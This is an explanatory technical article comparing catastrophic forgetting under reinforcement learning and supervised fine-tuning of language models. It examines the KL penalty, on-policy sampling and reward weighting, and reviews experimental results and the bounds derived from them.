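# Why reinforcement learning forgets less than supervised fine-tuning: on-policy sampling, KL penalty or reward

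## How do the two training methods differ, and how is forgetting measured?

A language model is trained in several rounds. In the first and longest, pretraining, it learns to predict text. Later rounds, together called post-training, make it an assistant that follows instructions, refuses harmful requests and handles particular kinds of problem. All of these rounds adjust the same weights, so training on a new task can reduce the model's performance on earlier abilities or behavior. This loss is called catastrophic forgetting, or forgetting for short, and researchers have studied it in neural networks since the late 1980s. It can affect any of the model's prior behavior, which includes its general skills and habits such as refusing to help with a crime.

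Post-training mainly uses two methods. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce given answers by raising their probability. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a scoring rule grades them, and training shifts probability toward the answers that scored well. Since 2025, several research groups have reported that reinforcement learning preserves far more of a model's prior behavior than SFT does. The groups disagree about why, since the two methods differ in several ways.

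*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how large the difference can be. The researchers trained Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model with 8 billion weights, on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines a few given numbers with basic arithmetic to reach a target. They then tested it on AlpacaEval, which measures how often a model's answers to ordinary chat requests beat GPT-4's. The win rate was 41.6% before the puzzle training, 0.0% after SFT on written solutions, and 42.0% after reinforcement learning on the same puzzles. Reinforcement learning also raised puzzle accuracy more, by 60.4 points against 25.5 for SFT. On AlpacaEval, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct went from 36.5% to 0.4% with SFT and to 34.6% with reinforcement learning.

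### The two objectives

Let π stand for the model in training and π(y|x) for the probability that it gives answer y to prompt x. An answer is a string of tokens (words or pieces of words), and its probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each taken given the prompt and the tokens before it. For a prompt x with a given answer a, the SFT loss is

L_SFT = −log π(a|x) = −Σₜ log π(aₜ | x, a₁, …, aₜ₋₁)

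where aₜ is the t-th token of the given answer. Training lowers this number, averaged over the dataset. It would be zero if the model were certain to give answer a, and it grows without limit as π(a|x) approaches zero. That holds even if the model already had a perfectly good answer of its own: SFT pulls toward the given wording regardless.

Reinforcement learning raises a different quantity:

J_RL = E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π‖π₀), with y sampled from π(·|x)

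Here r(x, y) is the reward for answer y, usually 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and E is the average over the model's samples. The second term is the KL penalty, which penalizes the model for moving away from the reference model π₀, a frozen model that is usually a copy of the starting model. The coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty, and setting β to 0 removes it. The answer y is on-policy data because the current model generates it. Answers from any other source, including earlier versions of the same model, are off-policy data.

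To raise the expected reward, policy gradient algorithms sample answers and reweight them. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, write the resulting loss, leaving out the penalty, in a form that makes the comparison with SFT easy:

L_RL = −E[A(x, y) · log π(y|x)], with y sampled from π(·|x)

The factor A(x, y) is the advantage, which weights each answer by how its reward compares with a baseline. Setting every weight to 1 and replacing the sampled y with an answer from the SFT dataset gives the SFT loss.

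REINFORCE, the basic policy gradient method, weights each answer by its reward. GRPO, the method used in most of the experiments on forgetting, samples a group of answers to each prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, is the answer's weight. Suppose the model writes five answers and two are correct. The average reward is 0.4 and the standard deviation is about 0.49, so each correct answer gets a weight of about +1.22 and each wrong one about −0.82. Training then makes the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all five are right or all five are wrong, every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes nothing to the reward part of the update.

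### KL divergence, in both directions

The KL divergence measures how far a distribution q is from a distribution p, averaged over samples from p:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(y) · log( p(y) / q(y) ), summed over all possible answers y

It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, and swapping the arguments changes the result. Take a prompt to which the starting model replies in prose 90% of the time and with a bare equation 10% of the time. After some training it does each half the time. With natural logarithms:

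KL(trained‖start) = 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.1) ≈ 0.51

KL(start‖trained) = 0.9 · ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.37

If training continues until prose has only a 1% chance, KL(trained‖start) becomes about 2.22 and KL(start‖trained) about 3.82, so the second is now larger. If prose disappears altogether, KL(trained‖start) reaches only ln 10, about 2.30, while KL(start‖trained) becomes infinite. The usual penalty in reinforcement learning is KL(trained‖start). It rises sharply when a model starts producing things that the original almost never produced, but, as the example shows, it can stay modest while an old behavior disappears. It also covers only the training prompts, so a model training on Countdown is not directly penalized for changing its replies to a request for a recipe.

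Many papers write "forward" or "reverse" KL without giving the arguments, and they use the labels inconsistently. Shenfeld and colleagues use "forward" for KL(start‖trained), while *Simple Recipe Works* (Hu, Shim and colleagues, 2026), a study of robot models, uses it for KL(trained‖start).

### Ingredients that differ

Chen and colleagues name three differences between GRPO and SFT: the source of the answers, the KL penalty, and the advantage that multiplies each answer's contribution. Most of the debate about forgetting concerns these three. Several methods have only some of these features, which makes them useful for comparison.

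| Method | Who writes the answers | On-policy? | Weight on each answer | KL penalty? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | A person or another model | No | 1 | No |
| Self-SFT | The starting model, once; correct answers only | Only at the very start | 1 | No |
| REINFORCE with 0/1 reward | The current model | Yes | 1 if correct, 0 if wrong | No |
| GRPO without the penalty | The current model | Yes | Advantage; negative for below-average answers | No |
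| GRPO with the penalty | The current model | Yes | Advantage; negative for below-average answers | Yes |
| Offline preference training (SimPO) | Other models | No | Raises a correct answer relative to a wrong one | No |

REINFORCE with a 0/1 reward amounts to SFT on the current model's own correct answers. It differs from Self-SFT mainly in how fresh the samples are, so a gap in forgetting between the two would suggest that freshness matters. For the last row, Shenfeld and colleagues wanted a method that learns from wrong answers without sampling from the model in training. They used SimPO because simply lowering the probability of wrong answers proved too unstable. SimPO's loss for a correct answer g and a wrong answer b is −log σ(log π(g|x) − log π(b|x) − 1), where σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the correct answer becomes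 more likely relative to the wrong one.

These rows leave out the optimizer settings, which often differ too. Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, argue that comparisons of SFT with reinforcement learning tend to vary the source of the answers together with the learning rate (how far each update moves the weights), the scale of the optimization, the clipping of large gradients and the density of supervision. Batch size, the number of examples used for each update, also belongs on this list because it determines how many updates the model gets from a given amount of data. Two passes over 12,000 examples give about 188 updates with batches of 128 and 1,500 with batches of 16. Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, note that small batches suit low learning rates because the model gets enough small steps to learn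 the task.

Supervision density is the amount of information in each training example. In SFT, every token of the given answer is a target, so a 300-token solution has 300 targets. A 0/1 reward gives only one score for the whole answer. Hu and colleagues estimate that reinforcement learning with sparse rewards provides around one bit per attempt, and that supervised examples can carry thousands of times more. A method that takes in less information per example may change the model less, whether the answers come from the model itself or another source.

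### Gain and drop

Chen and colleagues summarize each training run with two numbers. Gain is the rise in accuracy on the new task. Drop is the average fall in accuracy on all the other tasks:

gain = accuracy on the new task after training − accuracy before

drop = average over the other tasks of (accuracy before − accuracy after)

A positive drop means forgetting, and a negative drop means that the model got better at tasks it was not being trained on. Neither the drop nor the gain is very informative alone. A small drop is impressive only alongside a decent gain, because a model trained with a learning rate of zero would have no drop but would also learn nothing.

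The size of the measured drop depends on the choice of tests. Joshi and colleagues found that most of the drop in Qwen2.5-7B's scores came from tests where the model has to write something, such as code, mathematics or a reply to a harmful prompt. Scores fell less on tests with fixed answer options. Each drop that Chen and colleagues report is based on five tests, all of which require free-form output except MMLU, which is included only when it is not the training task, whereas four of the six language benchmarks that Shenfeld and colleagues used have fixed options. The same damage would probably produce a bigger drop on Chen and colleagues' tests, so drops from different studies cannot be compared directly.

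A fall in accuracy can also have different causes. A win rate of zero on AlpacaEval could come from lost knowledge, or from a model that still has the knowledge but replies to everything as if it were a puzzle. To investigate this, Shenfeld and colleagues fed random Wikipedia paragraphs to the original and trained models and compared which paragraphs each model represented as similar. On a scale where 1 means full agreement with the original model, the model trained with reinforcement learning scored 0.94 and the SFT model scored 0.56, at similar accuracy on the new task. This is decent evidence that SFT changed more than the format of the answers, though a model's representations can change without it losing an ability.

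### Three studies

Much of the debate goes back to three sets of experiments that different groups ran at about the same time.

Chen and colleagues used four chat models, two from the Llama 3 family (1 and 8 billion weights) and two from Qwen 2.5 (1.5 and 7 billion). They trained each on one of three tasks: IFEval, which checks whether a reply obeys explicit instructions; MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam; or Countdown. They measured the drop on the two tasks left out of training, a mathematics benchmark and two safety tests, WildJailbreak and WildGuardTest. For SFT, they took answers from the much larger Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and filtered out the wrong ones. For Self-SFT, the starting model wrote five answers to each prompt, and they kept the correct ones. GRPO also used five samples per prompt, with β set to 0.05. Every method made two passes over the data.

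On MMLU, Llama-3.1-8B gained 11.1 points with SFT and dropped 38.5. With GRPO it gained 14.6 and the drop was −0.2, essentially zero. This was the largest difference in forgetting between the two methods for this model. However, Joshi and colleagues later matched the GRPO gain using SFT with other settings, and also saw essentially no drop. On IFEval, the same model gained more from SFT than from GRPO (25.2 points against 18.4). GRPO caused some forgetting there, with a drop of 3.4, compared with 27.8 for SFT. For Qwen2.5-7B on MMLU, the SFT drop was 14.6, less than half of Llama's.

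Shenfeld and colleagues trained dozens of models with the two methods. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use, and a robot model, OpenVLA 7B, on picking up a can in simulation. For the mathematics and chemistry tasks, the SFT answers came from DeepSeek R1 and GPT-4o. Reinforcement learning used a success-or-failure reward with no KL penalty. Among the language models, the SFT runs differed in learning rate, schedule, batch size and number of passes over the data, while the reinforcement learning runs differed only in learning rate and in the number of updates on each batch of samples. They then plotted new-task accuracy against accuracy on older benchmarks. The outer edge of the plotted results, the Pareto frontier, shows the best retention that a method reached at each level of new-task accuracy. They kept the models within two points of this frontier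 and fitted a curve through them.

With reinforcement learning, the curve stays almost flat, as scores on the old benchmarks barely change while new-task accuracy rises. With SFT, it bends downward, most steeply in mathematics, where even small gains came with a sharp loss on the old benchmarks. Comparing frontiers is fairer than comparing one run of each method, because a single unlucky setting can't decide the result. However, the comparison depends on the range of settings tested, and the lowest SFT learning rate for the language models was 1e-5.

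In *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training*, Lai, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied forgetting over a longer series of tasks. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reads images and text, on seven visual question-answering tasks one after another, from school science to pathology slides. They measured forgetting as the model's final accuracy on each task minus its best accuracy at any point after training on that task, averaged over all seven. A more negative score means more forgetting. The last task always scores zero because no training follows it, so the average slightly understates the forgetting on the other six.

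SFT scored −10.4 and GRPO −2.3. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU that was not one of the training tasks, accuracy fell from 47.5% to 30.6% after SFT but was 48.3% after GRPO. Training on the tasks one after another does not explain most of SFT's drop, because SFT on all seven at once also lowered accuracy to 33.2%.

This study has the loosest controls of the three. SFT used a learning rate of 1e-5 and batches of 24, while GRPO used a learning rate of 1e-6 and batches of 512, and each result comes from a single run. GRPO also learned some tasks much less than SFT did. On the pathology questions, scores rose from 21.8% to 41.3% with GRPO and to 62.2% with SFT, and a model that learns less of a new task has less opportunity to forget old ones.

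### What an ablation can show

An ablation removes one ingredient from a training method and keeps the rest. The ingredient was necessary in that setup if forgetting returns without it, and unnecessary if nothing changes. Chen and colleagues discounted the KL penalty in most of their runs because removing it changed nothing. To test whether an ingredient is sufficient, researchers add it alone to a method that forgets and see whether the forgetting stops. Both experiments are needed because an ingredient can meet one condition without the other.

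Removing one ingredient at a time can mislead when ingredients interact. Suppose that on-policy data and a low learning rate are each enough to protect a model from forgetting. Removing either one from a run that has both would not increase forgetting, so two ablations would suggest that neither matters, even though the run needs at least one of them. If protection instead requires both, removing either one brings forgetting back, and two laboratories that each tested one ingredient could each conclude that they had found the cause.

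Hu and colleagues trained a robot model on a series of manipulation tasks using the reinforcement learning method GRPO and LoRA, a technique that freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. Their score for forgetting of earlier tasks was 0.3%. It rose to 78.7% when they replaced reinforcement learning with SFT, and to 40.9% when they kept reinforcement learning but dropped LoRA. When they replaced the large pretrained model with a small network of 12 million weights, the score was 11.4%, but this makes the small network look better than it was, because its final success rate on the tasks it had trained on was only 13.1%. They concluded that on-policy reinforcement learning alone is not sufficient to prevent forgetting in their setting. Yet Lai and colleagues updated all the weights of their model, without LoRA, and GRPO still caused little forgetting, so the need for LoRA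 in Hu and colleagues' experiments does not generalize to all setups.

Researchers can separate the effects of the training components by varying each one independently and running every combination. Piskorz and colleagues did this for distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's token probabilities, and found that forgetting varied far more with the learning rate than with the source of the text. Doing the same for the full comparison of SFT with reinforcement learning would take a lot of compute. Three components that are either on or off make eight combinations, five learning rates make that forty, and three repetitions of each make 120 runs. Lai and colleagues put one pass through their seven tasks at roughly 150 GPU-hours, so 120 runs of that size would take about 18,000.

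## Does reinforcement learning forget more without its KL penalty?

In most published comparisons, removing the KL penalty from GRPO changes forgetting only slightly. The penalty is a natural candidate for what protects prior behavior because it is the only part of GRPO meant to keep the model near its starting point, and it is also the easiest part to remove. Some comparisons find a larger change, and one study's tables fit poorly with its conclusion.

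### What the penalty does during training

The penalty can enter in two places. PPO (proximal policy optimization), the method that most developers used before GRPO, usually subtracts it from the reward. An answer y loses β · log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)), so it earns less if the current model finds it much likelier than the reference model does. GRPO leaves the reward alone and adds a separate term to the loss. For every token in a sampled answer, that term is

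β · (π₀/π − ln(π₀/π) − 1)

where π and π₀ are the probabilities that the current model and the reference model give to the token. The bracket is zero when the two agree and positive otherwise, and its average over the current model's samples is KL(π‖π₀). If the current model gives a token a probability of 0.6 and the reference model gives it 0.3, the bracket comes to 0.5 + 0.69 − 1 ≈ 0.19.

The KL penalty is computed on the answers the model has just generated for the new task's prompts, so it needs no old data. The only extra computation is running the frozen reference model over those answers. When training starts from the reference model, the two models are identical at the first update and the penalty has no effect. It grows as they diverge. If all the answers in a group are correct, every advantage is zero, so only the penalty moves the weights, pulling them back toward the reference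 model.

The recent experiments use small values of β, such as 0.01 or 0.05. Chen and colleagues give the distribution that training would reach if it could maximize the penalized objective exactly:

π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to 1. With β = 0.05, a reward of 1 multiplies the odds of a correct answer against a wrong one by e²⁰, or about 485 million. A model that starts out correct 10% of the time would end up correct practically always. With β = 1 the factor would be only 2.7, and the same model would stop at 23%. So a penalty of the usual strength does little to stop a model from abandoning wrong answers. What it can do is preserve the original mix of correct ones, because they all get the same multiplier. If the model used to solve a puzzle by algebra three times as often as by trial and error, the ideal solution keeps that ratio. Without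 the penalty, any mix of correct answers scores equally well.

Developers adopted the KL penalty mainly to stop models from over-optimizing an imperfect reward, but it also looks like a safeguard against forgetting. Lai and colleagues compare it to knowledge distillation in continual learning (training on one task after another), where a model learns a new task while also learning to reproduce the outputs of its earlier version.

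### Turning the penalty up: InstructGPT

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI used PPO to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The reward came from a second model that predicted which answers people would prefer, and a KL penalty discouraged the model from diverging from GPT-3 after SFT. Even with this penalty, reinforcement learning lowered scores on several public benchmarks, including the reading comprehension tests SQuADv2 and DROP.

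The team tried two remedies. They first raised the KL coefficient β in steps from its default of 0.02 to as much as 2.0. This cut the reward substantially, and the scores on the two reading tests never fully recovered. They also added a term to each update that raised the probability of ordinary text from GPT-3's pretraining data. At a suitable weight, this term reversed the drops on both tests while reducing the reward only slightly.

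So making the penalty on the new prompts a hundred times stronger preserved old abilities less well than some training on pretraining text. The comparison doesn't show why, because the pretraining term both constrains the model on old material and gives it more data to learn from. Still, this experiment covers the widest range of β of any described here. The later ones mostly compare a single small value with zero, so they can show whether a weak penalty matters but not what a strong one would do.

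### Turning it off

Chen and colleagues ran GRPO with the KL penalty (β = 0.05) and without it (β = 0). Gain and drop were similar across their models and tasks, except for the Llama models trained on IFEval, the instruction-following task. Those were also the only Llama runs in which penalized GRPO caused noticeable forgetting. The drop was 3.4 points for the 8-billion-parameter model and 1.6 for the 1-billion one, compared with at most 0.3 on MMLU and Countdown. So the penalty seemed to matter only where there was some forgetting for it to affect.

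The exception could be due to chance or to the prompts. IFEval prompts are ordinary requests with extra formatting rules, so they are closer to everyday chat than arithmetic puzzles are, and a KL penalty on them may protect more of the model's old behavior. But the Qwen models trained on the same prompts and showed no such exception. Repeated runs at several values of β would help settle the question.

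Shenfeld and colleagues' reinforcement learning runs used no KL penalty and caused little forgetting, so reinforcement learning can preserve prior behavior without one. They had no penalized runs for comparison, and a penalty might have reduced the small losses that remained.

A long series of tasks is a harder test, since drift can build up. Lai and colleagues repeated their seven-task series without the penalty, which they otherwise set at β = 0.01. After the last task, average accuracy across all seven was 59.5%, against 60.0% with the penalty. Accuracy on school science, the first task, was 93.0% in both cases. The largest difference was in geometry, where accuracy was 35.6% without the penalty and 38.4% with it.

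However, training without the penalty became unstable on the last three tasks, and the researchers had to restart from the previous task's checkpoint several times before it converged. They concluded that the penalty mainly stabilizes training and does not directly prevent forgetting. That conclusion is reasonable, but the 59.5% describes only the attempts that succeeded. A developer who ran the series without restarts might have ended up with a much worse model.

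Their tests of general ability are also less reassuring than the task scores. They used three benchmarks, each with and without an instruction to reason before answering, and four of the six scores were lower without the penalty. Most of these differences were two or three points. The largest was on POPE, which tests for hallucination by asking whether a given object appears in an image. With reasoning, the original model scored 86.6%, compared with 88.5% after GRPO with the penalty and 74.2% after GRPO without it. When the unpenalized model answered directly, it scored 87.6%, above the original model's 82.2%. It could evidently still recognize the objects, so the damage was probably in how it reasoned about them. The result comes from a single model after a troubled training run, but it is a clear case of prior behavior that degraded only without the penalty.

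Lou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting in Visual Continual Learning with Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, give error bars for the same comparison. They taught Qwen2-VL-2B, a small model that reads images and text, to classify 200 kinds of image in ten tasks of 20 classes, with five labeled examples per class. They also taught the 7-billion-weight version to detect objects in five tasks. They measured forgetting as the average drop from the best score on each earlier task to the final score on that task. For image classification, they averaged the results over three random orders of the classes. The table includes RaPO, their variant of GRPO.

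| Method | Forgetting, image classification | Forgetting, object detection |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO without the penalty | 22.87 ± 4.37 | 8.17 ± 2.52 |
| GRPO with the penalty | 20.02 ± 4.91 | 6.67 ± 2.71 |
| RaPO without the penalty | 6.13 ± 1.94 | 2.72 ± 1.36 |
| RaPO with the penalty | 4.69 ± 1.71 | 1.39 ± 1.20 |

Forgetting was lower and final accuracy was higher with the penalty in all four pairs, but the ranges overlap every time. If the ranges are standard deviations over three independent runs, the difference of 2.85 points in the top pair has a standard error of about 3.8. The data would then be consistent with a penalty that prevents a good part of the forgetting, has no effect, or makes forgetting slightly worse. Four results in the same direction are mild evidence for a real benefit, but they come from only two datasets and two related methods. The class orders also add noise. If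 both versions of a method used the same orders, the difference within each order would be more informative than these averages.

In the table, SFT on the same image classes had a forgetting score of 39.83, about 20 points worse than GRPO with the KL penalty. Without the penalty, GRPO still did 17 points better than SFT. Even if the penalty's small apparent benefit is real, most of GRPO's advantage over SFT in this setting must come from something else.

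The penalty can also reduce performance on the new task, which is one reason newer methods such as DAPO and GSPO leave it out. Wang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Group Pattern Selection Optimization*, trained two reasoning models on mathematics with and without the penalty, but did not measure forgetting. On two mathematics competitions and a science test, the smaller model averaged 43.9% with the penalty and 46.3% without it, and the larger model averaged 45.2% with it and 47.1% without it.

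### A benchmark on which reinforcement learning does forget

All of these ablations share a weakness, which is that removing the KL penalty reveals little if the task causes little forgetting anyway. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* that earlier studies used tasks that were too easy to retain. The datasets that Lai and colleagues used were two to seven years older than the model, which may have seen similar material in pretraining.

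Their own benchmark, MRCL, has five image-and-text tasks that other researchers released between May and October 2025: medical questions, finding the shortest path on a map, mathematics, jigsaw puzzles and financial charts. They chose recent tasks on which the untrained model scored poorly. They also found that the model's probability of producing the correct answers before training was generally lower than on Lai and colleagues' tasks.

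They then trained three sizes of Qwen3-VL on the five tasks in order. Their standard GRPO runs had no KL penalty, but they also trained the two smaller models with β = 0.04. The table compares average accuracy just after training on each task with average accuracy after all five.

| Model | Training | Just after each task (%) | At the end (%) | Fall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | SFT | 57.53 | 35.33 | 22.20 |
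| 2B | GRPO, no penalty | 55.90 | 44.29 | 11.61 |
| 2B | GRPO, β = 0.04 | 48.82 | 42.32 | 6.50 |
| 4B | SFT | 62.77 | 40.30 | 22.47 |
| 4B | GRPO, no penalty | 59.34 | 48.46 | 10.88 |
| 4B | GRPO, β = 0.04 | 58.67 | 52.15 | 6.52 |
| 8B | SFT | 62.59 | 42.59 | 20.00 |
| 8B | GRPO, no penalty | 66.06 | 56.56 | 9.50 |

GRPO without the penalty clearly forgets in this study. Path-finding accuracy fell most in all three models. The 4B model's accuracy rose from 20.8% before any training to 46.1% just after training on path-finding, then fell to 11.0% after the mathematics task that followed and finished at 15.3%, below where it started. GRPO's drops in accuracy were still about half of SFT's, so the study contradicts the idea that reinforcement learning is immune to forgetting but is consistent with the finding that it forgets less.

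The age of the tasks may not be the whole explanation. Luo and colleagues used a learning rate of 5e-6 for reinforcement learning, five times the one in Lai and colleagues' study, and larger steps could also cause more forgetting. Luo and colleagues' comparison with SFT also has a problem, because the SFT models learned to give answers without reasoning, whereas the GRPO models reasoned first.

Luo and colleagues conclude that the penalty fails to mitigate forgetting and makes the model learn less, but the table only partly supports this. The penalty reduced learning by 7.1 points for the 2B model but by only 0.7 for the 4B model, and accuracy fell less after learning with the penalty for both models. They base their conclusion on final accuracy, which combines learning and retention. The penalty lowered final accuracy by 2.0 points for the 2B model and raised it by 3.7 for the 4B model,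 which they describe as no consistent gain.

The 2B model's accuracy fell less with the penalty partly because the model had learned less to begin with. Its path-finding accuracy peaked at 25.9% with the penalty and 54.8% without it. The 4B model, however, learned path-finding better with the penalty (53.9% against 46.1%) and kept more of it (32.7% against 15.3%). Its accuracy on each of the other tasks that were followed by more training also fell less. The 4B result appears to be evidence that the penalty protected old tasks, though without error bars it is hard to know how strong that evidence is.

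### Which prompts the penalty covers

Luo and colleagues argue that the KL penalty should fail to prevent forgetting because GRPO measures drift only on new-task prompts, while forgetting is a change in behavior on old-task prompts. They expect the penalty to protect old tasks only when the new prompts are similar enough to the old ones. This explanation can be partly right even if their own ablation is ambiguous.

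(They also write that Shenfeld and colleagues credit part of the effect to GRPO's KL regularization. Those runs had no such term. What Shenfeld and colleagues proposed is that measured drift on the new task predicts forgetting, which is a separate claim.)

To show which kind of drift would be enough to control forgetting, Luo and colleagues prove a bound on how much reward a model can lose on an old task:

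|R_old(before) − R_old(after)| ≤ B · √(H · D / 2)

R_old is the average reward on the old task, measured before and after training on the new one. B is the largest possible difference in reward between two answers to the same prompt, and H is the maximum length of an answer in tokens. D is the average KL(before‖after) per token, measured on the earlier model's answers to old-task prompts.

The proof has three steps. First, the average rewards of two distributions over answers differ by at most B · V, where V is their total variation distance, the largest difference in the probability they give to any set of answers. Second, V is at most the square root of half the KL divergence, by Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory. Third, the KL divergence between whole answers is the sum of the divergences at each token, which is H · D.

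Suppose rewards are 0 or 1, answers have up to 200 tokens, and D is 0.0001. Then H · D / 2 is 0.01 and its square root is 0.1, so accuracy on the old task can have fallen by at most 10 points. If D is 0.001, the limit is about 32 points. If D is 0.01, the limit is 100 points, which rules out nothing. With answers of up to 2,048 tokens, the maximum in Luo and colleagues' training, the limit is about 32 points even when D is 0.0001.

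So the guarantee rules out serious forgetting only when drift on old prompts is very small. Large drift doesn't imply serious forgetting, because a model can reword its answers without making them worse. The bound also doesn't cover drift on new prompts. The same weights produce the answers to both, so a penalty on new prompts may well limit drift on old ones, but the theory doesn't establish by how much.

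The bound uses KL(before‖after), whereas GRPO's penalty uses KL(after‖before). Total variation distance is the same in both directions, so the argument for the bound also works with the two models swapped, provided that the later model writes the answers. The essential difference is which prompts each KL is measured on. InstructGPT fits this account, since the remedy that worked there was the one that used old text.

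### Penalizing drift in other ways

RaPO, a method from Lou and colleagues, complicates this explanation because it measures drift only on new-task prompts and still reduces forgetting a great deal. They observed that correct answers to the same prompt can differ widely in how far they have drifted from the previous task's model, yet GRPO gives them all the same reward. In a pilot experiment on groups in which every answer was correct, rewarding only the answers with below-average drift reduced forgetting, while rewarding only those with high drift increased it.

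RaPO adds a bonus to the reward for answers that drift little from π_prev, the model from the end of the previous task. An answer's drift is the average of log π(token) − log π_prev(token) over its tokens, with negative averages set to zero. The bonus is 0.5 · exp(−20 · drift), so a correct answer with a drift of 0.01 gets an extra 0.41, while one with a drift of 0.1 gets only 0.07. Because the bonus is part of the reward, it changes which answers in a group get the larger advantages. GRPO's standard KL penalty applies the same kind of pull toward the reference model regardless of an answer's reward.

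On the 200 image classes, adding this bonus to GRPO lowered forgetting from 20.02 to 8.38. Smoothing the scale of the advantages between tasks as well lowered it to 4.69. Forgetting was 9.43 when the reference model was the one from before all training instead of the previous task's model. That older model had not been trained on the earlier tasks, so staying near it does less to preserve what was learned from them.

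These results do not refute Luo and colleagues, who would expect drift on new prompts to be informative when, as here, the old and new prompts are very similar. Every prompt asks the model to classify an image, in the same words, and lists all the classes seen so far. But the standard penalty used the same prompts and had much less effect, so the choice of prompts cannot be the only reason for its weakness. The penalty's strength, reference model and place in the loss could also contribute.

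Luo and colleagues' own remedy, Continual Policy Optimization (CPO), tries to limit drift on old prompts without storing any. Near the old weights, the old-task KL divergence is approximately

½ · Σ Fₖ · (θₖ − θ′ₖ)²

where θₖ is a weight, θ′ₖ is its value at the end of the old task, and Fₖ is its Fisher information, a measure of how strongly a small change in that weight alters the model's answers on the old task. (This version ignores interactions between weights.) Calculating Fₖ would require old data, so CPO substitutes how far each weight moved while the model was learning the old task. The reasoning is that policy gradient updates tend to be larger for weights to which the answers are more sensitive. This holds only roughly, since the size of the movement also depends on how each weight's gradients relate to the reward.

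After each task, CPO marks the 2.5% of weights that moved most in the two larger models and the 10% that moved most in the 2B model. During later tasks, it adds a penalty proportional to the average distance of the marked weights from their previous values. The underlying reinforcement learning algorithm is GSPO, a relative of GRPO, run without a KL penalty.

| Model | Method | Just after each task (%) | At the end (%) |
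|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | GSPO | 64.70 | 49.89 |
| 2B | CPO | 65.34 | 53.82 |
| 4B | GSPO | 70.07 | 55.93 |
| 4B | CPO | 69.73 | 67.32 |
| 8B | GSPO | 69.36 | 55.56 |
| 8B | CPO | 69.23 | 67.48 |

For the 4B and 8B models, CPO removed most of the forgetting while barely reducing learning. The 2B model still lost 11.5 points, compared with 14.8 under GSPO. On eleven general benchmarks, the 4B model averaged 59.5% before training, 50.9% after GSPO and 64.3% after CPO. Its accuracy still fell on some of these benchmarks with CPO, including from 68.2% to 49.4% on RealWorldQA, which asks about everyday scenes.

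Two variations tested on the 4B model suggest that both the choice of protected weights and the form of the penalty matter. Protecting the same number of randomly chosen weights gave a final accuracy of 56.2%, hardly better than GSPO alone. Penalizing squared distances gave 57.4%. A squared penalty is very small for small movements, and many of the protected weights drifted a little.

Luo and colleagues also measured drift on old-task prompts and found it much lower with CPO than with GSPO throughout the series. This fits their explanation, but CPO restricts the weights themselves, which could also reduce forgetting for other reasons. A closer test would apply GRPO's ordinary penalty to a saved sample of old prompts, with the same β and reference model as on the new ones.

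## Does the reward itself protect prior behavior?

Even without a KL penalty, GRPO differs from SFT because the current model generates the answers and the reward sets the weight of each one. Experiments that vary the weights suggest that GRPO's particular weighting formula is not the main reason it causes little forgetting, although it sometimes helps. The role of the reward as a whole is less clear, because nobody seems to have measured forgetting in a model trained on its own samples with an uninformative reward.

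The reward affects training in three ways: it selects the answers that the model learns from, it can push down wrong answers, and it changes the size of the updates. Selection alone does not prevent forgetting. Chen and colleagues used the reward function to filter wrong answers out of their SFT data, and Llama-3.1-8B still had a drop of 38.5 points after SFT on MMLU. (A correctness reward is also indifferent to style, whereas SFT fits the style of the given answers, a difference that *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) links to forgetting in a simplified classifier.)

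### One group of answers under four methods

Suppose a model writes five answers to a prompt and their rewards are 1, 1, 0, 0, 0. As in the earlier example, GRPO gives the correct answers a weight of +1.22 and the wrong ones −0.82. Without dividing by the standard deviation, it would give them +0.6 and −0.4. REINFORCE uses the rewards themselves as weights, so the three wrong answers get a weight of 0 and don't affect the update. RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out) subtracts the average of the other four rewards from each reward. A correct answer gets a weight of 1 − 0.25 = +0.75 and a wrong one gets 0 − 0.5 = −0.5.

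| Method | Each correct answer | Each wrong answer | If all five are correct | If all five are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | +1.22 | −0.82 | 0 | 0 |
| GRPO without the division | +0.60 | −0.40 | 0 | 0 |
| RLOO | +0.75 | −0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| REINFORCE, 0/1 reward | +1 | 0 | +1 each | 0 |

When all the rewards in a group are equal, GRPO and RLOO make no update, apart from any KL penalty. REINFORCE also makes no update when every answer in the group is wrong, but it raises the probability of every answer when all are correct.

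The negative weights look like an extra force against wrong answers, but the average update points the same way without them. Suppose there are only two possible answers, a correct one with probability 0.4 and a wrong one with probability 0.6, and training adjusts the log-odds of the correct one. The log-probability of the correct answer has a gradient of 0.6 with respect to the log-odds, and that of the wrong answer has a gradient of −0.4. Averaged over the group of five, the updates are:

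REINFORCE: (2 · 1 · 0.6 + 3 · 0 · (−0.4)) / 5 = 0.24

GRPO without the division: (2 · 0.6 · 0.6 + 3 · (−0.4) · (−0.4)) / 5 = 0.24

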